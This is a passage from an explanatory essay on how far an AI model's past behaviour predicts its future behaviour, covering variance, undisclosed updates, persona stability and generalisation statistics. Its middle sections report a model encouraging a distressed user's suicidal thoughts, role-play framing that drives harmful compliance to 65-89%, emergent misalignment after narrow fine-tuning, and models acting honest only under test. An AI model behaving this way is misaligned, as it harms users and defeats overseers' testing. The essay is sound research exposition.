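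They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". For programming tasks, they calculated it from the automatic tests that the code has to pass. If the code passes a test in 80% of runs, the error is 0.2, with 0.04 from bias (0.2²) and 0.16 from variance (0.8 × 0.2), so variance accounts for 80% of it. If the code passes in only 20% of runs, the error is 0.8 and the variance is still 0.16, which is 20% of it. Rabanser and colleagues' formula gives 0.36 in both cases because it measures only how much the results vary, not how many are wrong.

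Hägele and colleagues ran models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini at least 30 times on most questions, which covered science, programming and safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so they also compared different runs of the same question. Longer runs again had a larger share of variance, although they were about as accurate as shorter ones. A model may also write more when it is already making mistakes, so this doesn't show that long reasoning causes random errors.

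In the Qwen3 family, the share of error due to variance between runs fell with model size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed the same or rose, though the trend there was noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors overall, and improved fastest on the hardest questions. A user who switches to a larger model can therefore expect fewer mistakes on hard questions, but a larger share of those mistakes may be ones the model wouldn't repeat on another run.

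Running a model several times and averaging its answers reduces this kind of error. With four runs, the variance in the example falls from 0.16 to 0.04. Total error falls from 0.2 to 0.08 where the code usually passes the test, but only from 0.8 to 0.68 where it usually fails, because averaging doesn't reduce bias. Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions and confirmed that variance falls in this way. But averaging doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a file.

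If many errors on long tasks are random, a single failure or success is weak evidence of a lasting flaw or strength. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, most of their tasks had a known right answer, and they acknowledge that bias, or consistent error, could dominate where developers have trained a model towards the wrong objective.

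### When the model changes

People usually use a model for months, during which the provider may replace it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Between the two versions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed. When they ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed, so random variation between runs can't explain most of the change.

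Their best-known result concerned prime numbers. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 primes in March but only 2.4% in June. Many readers concluded that the model had become much worse at mathematics. In their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that the test included no composite (non-prime) numbers. They reported that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither version could really tell the two apart, so the apparent decline was only a change in the default guess.

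Chen and colleagues' revised paper adds 500 composite numbers to the test, and GPT-4's accuracy falls from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. A model would score 50% by always answering "composite" or always answering "prime". The June version did about as well as that, but the March version must have been doing more than guessing, at least with the revised paper's prompt.

The prompt asked the model to work step by step. The March version did so, in answers that averaged 638 characters, while the June version's answers averaged four. When Chen and colleagues asked both versions for only a yes or no, the March version's accuracy was 59.6% and the June version's was 51.0%. Most of the March version's advantage therefore came from writing out the steps, which the June version had stopped doing.

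Narayanan and Kapoor's more general point, that a model's capability differs from its behaviour, still holds after the revision. Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a later republication of their article, explains that a model may be able to do something without doing it in response to a particular prompt. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability, only that it now needed slightly different prompts. The main practical implication is that when a prompt stops working, it is worth rewording it before looking for another model.

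The difference between capability and behaviour is clearer in programming. GPT-4's answers to 50 easy problems ran and passed the tests 52% of the time in March and only 10% in June. The June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, which a person would ignore but which stopped the code from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version's success rate rose to 70%. The model had become better at programming, but the update would still have broken any product that ran its answers automatically.

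### Updates that are better on average

An update can also leave average accuracy almost unchanged while altering many individual answers. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between March and June, but 12.2% of its answers changed. If no answer changed from one wrong option to another, 8.2% of the questions went from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, yet 27.9% of its answers changed, so as many as 14% of the questions may have gone from right to wrong. A user who had learned which topics a model handled well by checking its answers in March would have found that knowledge out of date by June.

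Engineers call an update backward compatible if whatever worked before still works. One way to measure this for a language model is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. On the medical exam, GPT-4's share was between about 90% and 95%, depending on how many of the changed answers went from one wrong option to another.

A more accurate update can even make things worse for someone who has learned to work with the old version. The assistant in the earlier example gets ten tasks in 100 wrong, all involving tables, and its user checks the tables and corrects every error. If an update fixed the table errors but introduced five errors scattered among the other 90 tasks, accuracy would rise from 90% to 95%, but a user who still checked only the tables would miss all five. Even if the user heard about the change and checked ten tasks at random instead,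 4.5 errors would remain on average.

Users can't adjust to updates they don't know about. The software developer Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse and thought people were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. But he complained that OpenAI published no proper release notes, and asked how anyone could build dependable software on a model that changed in "completely undocumented and mysterious ways".

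Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers still update models without changing their names. He describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Kaplan argues that researchers often report such changes without showing that they are larger than chance. He recommends first comparing a model with itself, as Chen and colleagues did with the opinion survey. Suppose a model gives four harmful answers in 1,000 before an update and nine in 1,000 after it. The rate has more than doubled, but if the update changed nothing, 13 harmful answers would still split at least this unevenly between the two versions about 27% of the time. Detecting a change this small takes many more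 questions.

Some providers offer dated versions of their models through an API, the interface that other programs use to call a model. Chen and colleagues could compare the March and June versions only because OpenAI was still running both. A company that uses a dated version won't have its model replaced without notice, but it will have to switch if the provider retires that version.

Other parts of a product can also change while the model stays the same. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current. A technician then follows it, although no single part of the system appears to have failed. They argue that evidence of reliability applies only to the exact configuration that produced it. Whenever the model, prompt, tools or documents change, the company should record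 the change and retest whatever it affects. People who use a chatbot through an ordinary chat window usually can't do this because they don't know when any of these things changed.

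## Do language models have stable dispositions?

If a model gave the same answers in every run and every wording, and its provider never updated it, that would establish the first premise of the argument from past behaviour, that the system has behaved consistently. The second premise, that a stable disposition explains this behaviour, would still need separate evidence, because a disposition also concerns what the model would do in situations it has not faced.

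### What it means to call a model honest

A sugar cube is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an object can seemingly have a disposition without behaving in any particular way, so objects can differ only in how they might behave. Two language models could therefore have identical records of behaviour even if only one is honest.

According to the simple conditional analysis, an object is disposed to give response R to stimulus S if and only if it would give R if S occurred. Sugar, for example, is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* reports that most philosophers think counterexamples have refuted this analysis, though Choi and Gundersen have defended it.

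*Teleological Dispositions* credits Bird with a counterexample about a poison and its antidote. The poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it, but someone who swallows it and then takes the antidote survives. The conditional "if someone swallowed it, they would die" is false in this case, even though the substance is still poisonous. Philosophers say that the antidote masks the disposition, much as packing masks the fragility of a glass. In another kind of counterexample, the disposition disappears as soon as the stimulus arrives. If a safety device cuts off a live wire the instant anything touches it, the wire is live but would not conduct electricity if someone touched it.

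"The model is honest" has the same problem. A first attempt at a conditional might be that if someone asks the model a question, it won't assert anything that contradicts its own information. If a company instructs the model never to mention a fault in one of the company's products, and the model tells a customer that the product is fine, the conditional is false. The instruction may have masked the model's honesty, or the model may never have been honest. To investigate, someone could remove the instruction and ask again, or keep it and ask about other products.

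Without such a check, people could blame every lie on a mask, some unusual feature of the request, and calling the model honest would no longer predict anything. Some philosophers try to repair the conditional by adding "under normal conditions", which works tolerably well for poison because people broadly agree on what normal conditions are. But each product built on a language model has its own hidden instructions, tools and users, so anyone who calls a model honest has to specify which conditions they mean.

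The conditional can also be true when the disposition is missing. A model that told the truth only when it recognised a test would satisfy the conditional in every test without being honest.

A single disposition can also produce many behaviors. A heavy object is hard to push and hard to stop, and it presses down the pan of a scale. Similarly, honesty could explain why a model both declines to invent references and admits that its program failed a test, but developers could also have trained these habits separately. If training a model only to stop inventing references also made it more truthful about failed tests, that would be evidence of a shared cause.

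### What psychologists learned from people

Psychologists long disagreed about whether people have traits of this kind. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that behaviour in one situation is only weakly related to behaviour in another. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites his book for the finding that correlations between people's broad traits and their specific actions rarely exceed about 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

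Seymour Epstein replied that single actions are noisy, and that averages over many occasions are stable. Both could be right. Suppose that any two single actions correlate at 0.20. A standard formula then gives the correlation between two averages of k actions as 0.2k/(1 + 0.2(k − 1)), and a similar one gives the correlation between such an average and a single new action:

| Actions in each average | Correlation with another average | Correlation with one new action |
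|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

If single actions correlate with each other at 0.2, their average can never correlate with the next single action at more than √0.2, or about 0.45, however many actions are averaged. Similarly, a language model's score on a large benchmark can be almost perfectly repeatable and still predict poorly what the model will do on one particular occasion.

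In 1995 Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that people are often consistent in an "if-then" way, behaving similarly each time they are in a particular kind of situation. Someone may be reliably patient with children and reliably short with colleagues. An average would correctly describe this person as moderately patient, but it would not predict how they treat either group.

Suppose one chatbot always reviews code frankly and flatters poets, while another flatters programmers and reviews poetry frankly. If each reviews as much code as poetry, both are frank half the time and get the same score for frankness. The score alone is no better than a coin toss for predicting whether a particular review will be frank. Someone who knows the pattern can predict this for every review, even though neither chatbot treats code and poetry the same way.

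It is harder to predict from this pattern how the first chatbot will review a business plan. It might be frank about code because a computer can prove the mistakes, in which case it will probably flatter the entrepreneur. Or it might flatter poets because they sound personally attached to their work, in which case its answer will depend on how attached the entrepreneur sounds. Both explanations fit every review so far. An if-then pattern carries over to a new setting only if the observer has identified the right condition.

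Some researchers now define a model's character in this conditional way. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as a set of characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes. A person can write formally at work and casually with friends and still have one persona, because the persona and the situation together predict what they write.

*Beyond Static Personas* (2026) looks for such patterns inside models. It compares activity in parts of the network that respond to situations, using 1,200 questions on each of four topics. Questions on the same topic produced similar activity, which fits the idea that a model responds similarly to situations it represents similarly. But questions on the same topic also share vocabulary, and the analysis searched for the directions that best separate the topics, so some clustering was likely even if the model has nothing resembling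 a personality.

### Consistent opinions

If language models have values, their opinions should stay much the same when someone rewords a question. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, tested this with about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They compared answers across paraphrases, related questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations. The models included Llama 3 and GPT-4o.

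The inconsistency measure is 0 when a model gives the same probabilities to "support" and "oppose" each time, and about 0.46 when it switches completely between them. The table shows the results for related questions on controversial American topics. The base model has learned to predict text, but its developers have not yet trained it to be an assistant.

| | Average | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
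|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3, assistant | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3, base model | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Large models were about as consistent as people, or more so. The assistant version of Llama 3 was almost perfectly consistent on women's rights and very inconsistent on euthanasia. It was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, as on controversial ones.

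The comparison somewhat overstates the models' consistency relative to people's. People had to choose an answer, but Moore and colleagues could read the models' probabilities. The measure therefore records a complete reversal when a person switches from "yes" to "no", but only a small difference when a model's support for "yes" falls from 60% to 40%, even though the model's preferred answer has also changed.

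It is also unclear whether values produced the consistency. Moore and colleagues added the name of a value, such as "universalism", to questions from a standard survey. If the models' answers depended on such values, we might expect the name of the relevant value to affect the answers most, but the names of unrelated values affected them more. A single word is a crude way to invoke a value, so this result doesn't rule out values as the cause.

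A model with consistent opinions may still describe its own personality inconsistently. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that models' self-descriptions shifted when the questionnaire changed its form, while people's stayed much the same.

### What models say about themselves

The easiest way to learn about a model's character is to ask it. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the answers predict how models behave. Twelve assistant models filled in a questionnaire on self-control and another on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They then did tasks adapted from psychology, in which they played a card game that measures risk-taking, matched words to social groups, rated their confidence in factual answers, and judged moral dilemmas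 before and after a user disagreed with them.

On the questionnaires, the models appeared to have stable personalities. In a comparison of six base models with their assistant versions, training reduced the variation in Big Five scores by 40%. But only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised how agreeable it rated itself but had little effect on how often it gave in to the user.

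Han and colleagues' results show that differences in how models describe themselves are a poor guide to differences in how they behave. They conclude that current training shapes what models output rather than their dispositions, but their evidence doesn't quite establish that. They looked for correlations within each model, across runs that differed only in temperature, random seed and the wording of a general instruction. If a model always described itself as cautious and always behaved cautiously, its caution wouldn't vary, so the study would find no correlation even though the model's behaviour matched its self-description.

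Broad traits also predict single actions poorly in people, so Kocielnik and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, tried narrower questions. They asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game, rather than whether it was cautious in general. They tested 11 models, sometimes with the questions and the task in one conversation and sometimes in separate ones.

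The first two columns of the table show how closely the models' self-descriptions matched their behaviour. The last column shows how much their behaviour stayed the same when the questions were no longer in the conversation. "Honesty" here means confidence that matches the facts.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Behaviour unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
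| Risk in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Giving in to the user | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Kocielnik and colleagues asked models how readily they would give in to a user. The models' answers seemed to match their behavior, but only while those answers were still in the conversation, because the questions had acted as a prompt. When the researchers moved the questions to a separate conversation, the models behaved differently and their answers no longer matched what they did.

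On social bias, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them, and did so almost identically in both kinds of conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that a model's dispositions depend on context and may not persist. For bias, though, a more natural interpretation is that the models had a very stable disposition and described it wrongly.

The models behind these averages differed widely. Only two of the 11, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, had a clearly positive link overall between what they said in one conversation and what they did in another. Finding that one model describes itself accurately is therefore little reason to expect the same of another.

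### How firmly does the default character hold?

Developers train models to play a helpful character, usually called the Assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how firmly three openly available models keep to it. They asked each model to play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes while it writes. They averaged these numbers over all the characters and subtracted the result from the average for the model's default behaviour. The difference is a direction in the model's activations, and a response's position along it shows how Assistant-like the model is at that moment.

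Other AI models then played users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant persona when they helped with coding and writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

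Lu and colleagues call this movement "persona drift", but their analysis points to an if-then pattern, in which the model's response depends on the user's latest message, more than to a gradual loss of character as the conversation gets longer. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the response had moved from the one before. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model in character, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature drew it away. The earlier conversation still matters indirectly, because it affects what the user says next.

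Leaving their default character, the Assistant, made models more likely to behave harmfully. Lu and colleagues asked models to play a role and answer a harmless question, then made a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the second answer was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance explained only part of this, because an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

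When users asked harmful questions directly, the three models gave harmful answers between 0.5% and 4.5% of the time. When the instructions also told a model to play someone likely to comply, the rate rose to between 65% and 89%. A tester who used only the direct questions would have concluded that these models had a firm disposition to refuse, and would have been wrong about how they behaved when playing a role.

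Lu and colleagues also found a way to keep a model in its Assistant character. They set a minimum position along the Assistant direction. If the model's activations fall below the minimum, the software raises them to it, and otherwise it leaves them unchanged. This reduced harmful answers to the role-playing requests by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. They used these same tests to choose the best of many settings, so the real benefit may be a little smaller.

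None of the three models is among the most capable today, and real users may behave differently from simulated ones. Still, the results are evidence of a default disposition that persists in some conversations but not in others. Lu and colleagues write that training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant.

### Narrow training, broad change

Some of the best evidence that models have broad traits comes from accidents in training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't tell the user. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some of those answers were about wanting to harm people. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

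Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct and incorrect answers. They then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. Copies trained on incorrect answers in any one field became broadly misaligned, while copies trained on correct answers did not. For example, one copy trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

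Training a model to give bad advice about cars also led it to recommend crime. This is hard to explain if models have only local habits, because the training should then have affected only its advice about cars. It makes more sense if both kinds of answer depend on something they share. Wang and colleagues found a candidate inside the network, a pattern of activity that they interpret as a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained copies.

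Researchers at Anthropic offer an explanation in terms of character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, suggest that each training example works as evidence about what sort of person would answer in that way. As a simplified illustration, suppose the network starts out almost certain that the Assistant is careful. A careful programmer slips an unrequested flaw into code 1% of the time, and a careless or malicious one does so 50% of the time:

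| | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| After one unrequested flaw | 39% | 40% | 20% |
| After two unrequested flaws | 1% | 66% | 33% |
| After two flaws the user asked for | 97% | 2% | 1% |

The last row is based on the assumption that all three would comply equally often if the user asked for a flaw, perhaps for a lesson on security. In that case, the flaw is not evidence about character. Experiments that Marks and colleagues describe match this prediction. When researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests to ask for it explicitly, the model did not become broadly misaligned.

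*Story Imprinting* (2026) found that when models are trained on third-person stories about human characters, the characters' traits can transfer to the Assistant, even though the training contains no examples of the Assistant. This is hard to explain if the Assistant's behaviour consists of separate responses to separate kinds of request.

Other explanations remain possible. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), some researchers attribute the effect to a misaligned persona already present in the model, others to the intent that the training examples imply, and others to the training process. Measured rates of misalignment also change substantially when different judges score the same answers, and the usual measure doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

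Researchers also disagree about how common the effect is. Earlier work found it in models of many families and sizes, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both very large. Models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance, so a model can evidently learn bad behavior in one area without behaving differently elsewhere.

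The misalignment is also uneven across questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Some of the model's weak points may therefore have existed before they were visible in its behaviour.

These traits may be broad, but they are easy to change. Training on a few thousand examples can make a model misaligned, and Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 harmless examples to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Few people would expect a malicious person to change so easily. Ordinary use doesn't change a model in this way, but companies often train a model further for their own products, after which its earlier record may no longer describe how it behaves.

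### Role, character or local habit?

In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed treating a chatbot's conversation as role play, in which the model can produce many characters and the conversation so far determines which one it plays. Marks and colleagues draw on the same idea but argue that training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves. Han and colleagues come closest to a third position, that a model's behaviour has many regularities but no lasting traits underlie them.

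These positions lead to different expectations when a company assigns a model that has been honest with customers to negotiate with suppliers. If the model is playing a role, its behavior should depend on what sort of negotiator its instructions and the suppliers' messages suggest, and a hard-bargaining tone might be enough to make it bluff. If training has selected a stable character, the model should negotiate as an honest person would, perhaps withholding the highest price the company would pay but not inventing a rival offer. If it has only local habits, its record with customers is almost no evidence of how it will negotiate, and the company needs to test it in negotiations.

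None of the three accounts fits all the evidence. Local habits can't easily explain why bad advice about cars leads to bad advice about money. A firmly selected character would not comply with up to 89% of harmful requests because someone told it to play a different part. Pure role play doesn't explain why the models returned so reliably to the Assistant when users asked for help with code. A character that training selects but only partly secures fits these results better. If so, the model's honesty in negotiations would depend on how strongly the new setting pushes it toward a different character.

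Developers may be able to make a model's character more stable. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes how leading companies train assistants to have traits such as curiosity and thoughtfulness, though the companies don't publish all the details. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* calls the company's own efforts to shape its models' characters "more of an art than a science".

Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a system's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. On one view, the network is like a simulator with no aims of its own that only works out what the character would do. On another, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant because doing so serves them. The two kinds of network would behave the same way as long as playing the Assistant served those goals. In a setting where it didn't, the second would behave differently, and even an accurate judgement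 of the Assistant's character would predict the wrong behaviour.

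## How much does a good record prove about new settings?

Suppose a language model has answered 3,000 of an online shop's customers, and the shop has found no serious errors in the answers. It now plans to use the model in a country where it has never traded. The 3,000 answers are limited evidence even about how the model will answer the next customer at home. Even if they reflect a real disposition, the shop still needs a reason to accept the third premise of the argument from past behaviour, that the disposition will operate in the new setting.

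### What a clean record rules out

If a model fails each request independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n requests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, because any higher failure rate would produce a clean record even less often. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

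For the shop, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A model with a failure rate above 0.1% would have had less than a 5% chance of handling all 3,000 requests without a failure. The bound isn't an estimate of the model's actual failure rate, which could be zero.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications. A surgeon who has cut no bile ducts in 60 operations could still have a true injury rate as high as 5%. The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug side effects. If only 60 of the shop's 3,000 customers wrote in German, the bound for German requests is 5%, not the 0.1% for all requests.

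The shop can use the rule only if it notices failures. If its checks catch only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.2%. The trials also have to be independent. If the shop made its 3,000 requests by rewording 100 questions, they may be worth little more than 100 trials, for which the bound is 3%. Benchmarks often have this problem. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, cites evidence that different models' results on questions from the same benchmark are highly correlated, partly because the questions are similar in meaning. The questions therefore aren't a random sample of problems.

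Finally, future requests have to come from the same mix as the tested ones. A new setting breaks this condition.

### A kind of request nobody tested

If a share w of future requests is of a new kind, the overall failure rate is (1 − w) times the rate on familiar requests plus w times the rate on new ones. A clean record of n trials limits the failure rate on familiar requests to 3/n, but by itself it doesn't limit the rate on new requests, which could be as high as 100%. If 2% of requests are new, the upper bound on the overall failure rate after 3,000 clean trials is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100%, or about 2.1%.

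| Clean trials, familiar kind | Clean trials, new kind | Bound on overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 2.98% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 2.10% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 2.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0 | 2.00% |
| 3,000 | 150 | 0.14% |

Increasing the familiar trials from 3,000 to three million lowers the bound by only 0.1 percentage points, because nearly all the remaining risk is in requests nobody has tried. Adding 150 trials of the new kind instead lowers the bound to 0.14%.

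*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) uses a less pessimistic method than assuming that the model fails on every new request. It estimates the risk from each kind of input as that kind's share of use divided by 2 + t, where t is the number of clean tests of that kind. This amounts to treating every failure rate as equally likely before testing. An untested kind contributes half of its share, so the shop's estimate stays just above 1% however many familiar requests it tests. After 48 clean tests of the new kind, that kind contributes only 0.04%.

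The shop wouldn't have this problem if it had drawn its 3,000 trials at random from its future requests. About 60 would have been of the new kind, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.1% for the whole mix. When the tests don't match use, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests re-weighting the results by how often each kind of case should occur. If refunds made up half of the tests but will make up a tenth of requests, their results should count for a tenth. Re-weighting can't help with kinds of request that weren't tested, because they have no results to weight.

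A good record can also lead to a larger untested share. A shop whose model has handled refunds without a serious error will be tempted to give it complaints, and then contract disputes. In the new country, every request may be a kind the shop has never tested. The untested share, w, would then be 100%, and so would the bound, so the record alone would provide no guarantee.

### Many rules fit one record

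The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same difficulty without statistics in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Suppose we choose a future date and call an object "grue" if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, the ones first examined after that date will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, those will be blue. Examining more emeralds before that date doesn't help us decide between the two theories, because each one fits both, and philosophers therefore say that the evidence underdetermines the theory.

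Goodman answered that people should extrapolate with terms that have a history of successful predictions, such as "green", rather than terms that lack one, such as "grue". "Honest" has such a history, but that history comes almost entirely from predictions about people, so the word gives less support to predictions about a language model.

"Grue" seems contrived because an emerald's colour doesn't depend on when someone digs it up. It is less contrived to suppose that a model is honest in conditions like those of its training and testing, but elsewhere writes whatever completes the task. Training could produce such a model, since developers can reward only the behaviour they see, and some models can tell when they are probably being tested.

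McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found that ordinary training produces models that fit the same record in different ways. Starting from the same copy of BERT, they trained 100 models to judge whether one sentence implies another. The training runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting values of a small final layer. On the usual test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same answer to an average of 93.1% of the questions.

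McCoy and colleagues then used a test designed to expose shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This assumption often works, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this one, the 100 models scored between 0% and 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Their scores on the usual test didn't indicate which models would do better on these swaps.

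The models that scored near zero were still behaving consistently. They had apparently learned to rely on the shortcut and kept relying on it in the new test. Their disposition carried over to the new setting, as the third premise requires, but an observer would have inferred a different disposition from the usual scores. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work by Juneja and colleagues found that the models that used grammar and those that used the shortcut had ended up in separate regions of the space of possible parameters, so they were different solutions to the training task.

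The results also give some support for extrapolation, because the 100 models performed fairly consistently on five of the unusual test's six main categories. A good score on the usual test was a poor guide to only part of the new material, but one could not tell from the score which part.

### Underspecified training

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for the same pattern in other kinds of system. They call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models with similar scores on the usual test. If those models behave differently outside that test, arbitrary details of training determine which behaviour users get.

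Researchers trained one image classifier 50 times, changing only the random starting point. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was at most weakly related to its accuracy on pixelated ones.

The researchers also trained ten copies of a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from training than on the standard test. Only 287 photographs came from the new camera type, and results vary more by chance in small samples, but a statistical test suggested that sample size was unlikely to explain all of the extra variation. Two of the copies gave about equally reliable probabilities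 for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities differed markedly for the new one.

A hospital could retrain a program several times and treat disagreement between the copies as a warning. Agreement would be less informative, because copies can share a mistake. D'Amour and colleagues describe a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink helped predict the right answer in the training pictures, so we should expect every well-trained copy to use it. The copies would then all fail on patients whom no doctor had examined.

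Ordinary test scores still partly predict how a model will perform on unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour and colleagues note that larger models trained on more data tend to do better on a wide range of difficult tests, roughly in line with their ordinary scores. A model that scores 95% will probably do better on damaged photographs than one that scores 70%, but two models that both score 95% may perform very differently on them.

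Training a leading language model 100 times would cost far too much, so the evidence about current models is less direct. Fodor instead cites studies of how a model's scores change when the questions change. In one, GPT-4 scored almost 100% on some versions of a task about other people's false beliefs and 0% on slightly different versions. In another, it correctly answered 65% of publicly available physics questions and 26% of new ones generated by software. Fodor concludes that benchmark scores aren't a reliable indicator of a model's general abilities.

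Most of Fodor's examples come from models of GPT-4's generation, and newer ones may pass the tests that those models failed. His conclusion also seems too strong if ordinary scores and performance on unfamiliar inputs tend to improve together. But the gap he describes persists in some settings. When Rabanser and colleagues tested newer models, rewording usually did little harm in airline customer service but made several leading models much less accurate on the GAIA questions. An airline that saw only its own results could easily have concluded that wording no longer mattered.

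### Why a longer record leaves the odds alone

Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after some evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. A longer record therefore changes the odds only if the added evidence is more likely under one of the hypotheses.

Suppose an observer thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that a model behaves well everywhere rather than only in conditions like the tests. A clean test record is certain under both hypotheses, so the odds are still 9 to 1 after ten clean trials or ten million. If the second hypothesis implies that the model always misbehaves outside those conditions, the chance that it behaves well in a new setting unlike the tests remains 90%.

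A clean record seems more persuasive than this because it does rule out other possibilities. In the next example, the observer also thinks the model may be generally careless, failing 1% of the time wherever it is used:

| Hypothesis | Before testing | After 300 clean trials | After 1,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves well everywhere | 45% | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| Behaves well only in conditions like the tests | 5% | 9.5% | 10.0% |
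| Fails 1% of the time everywhere | 50% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

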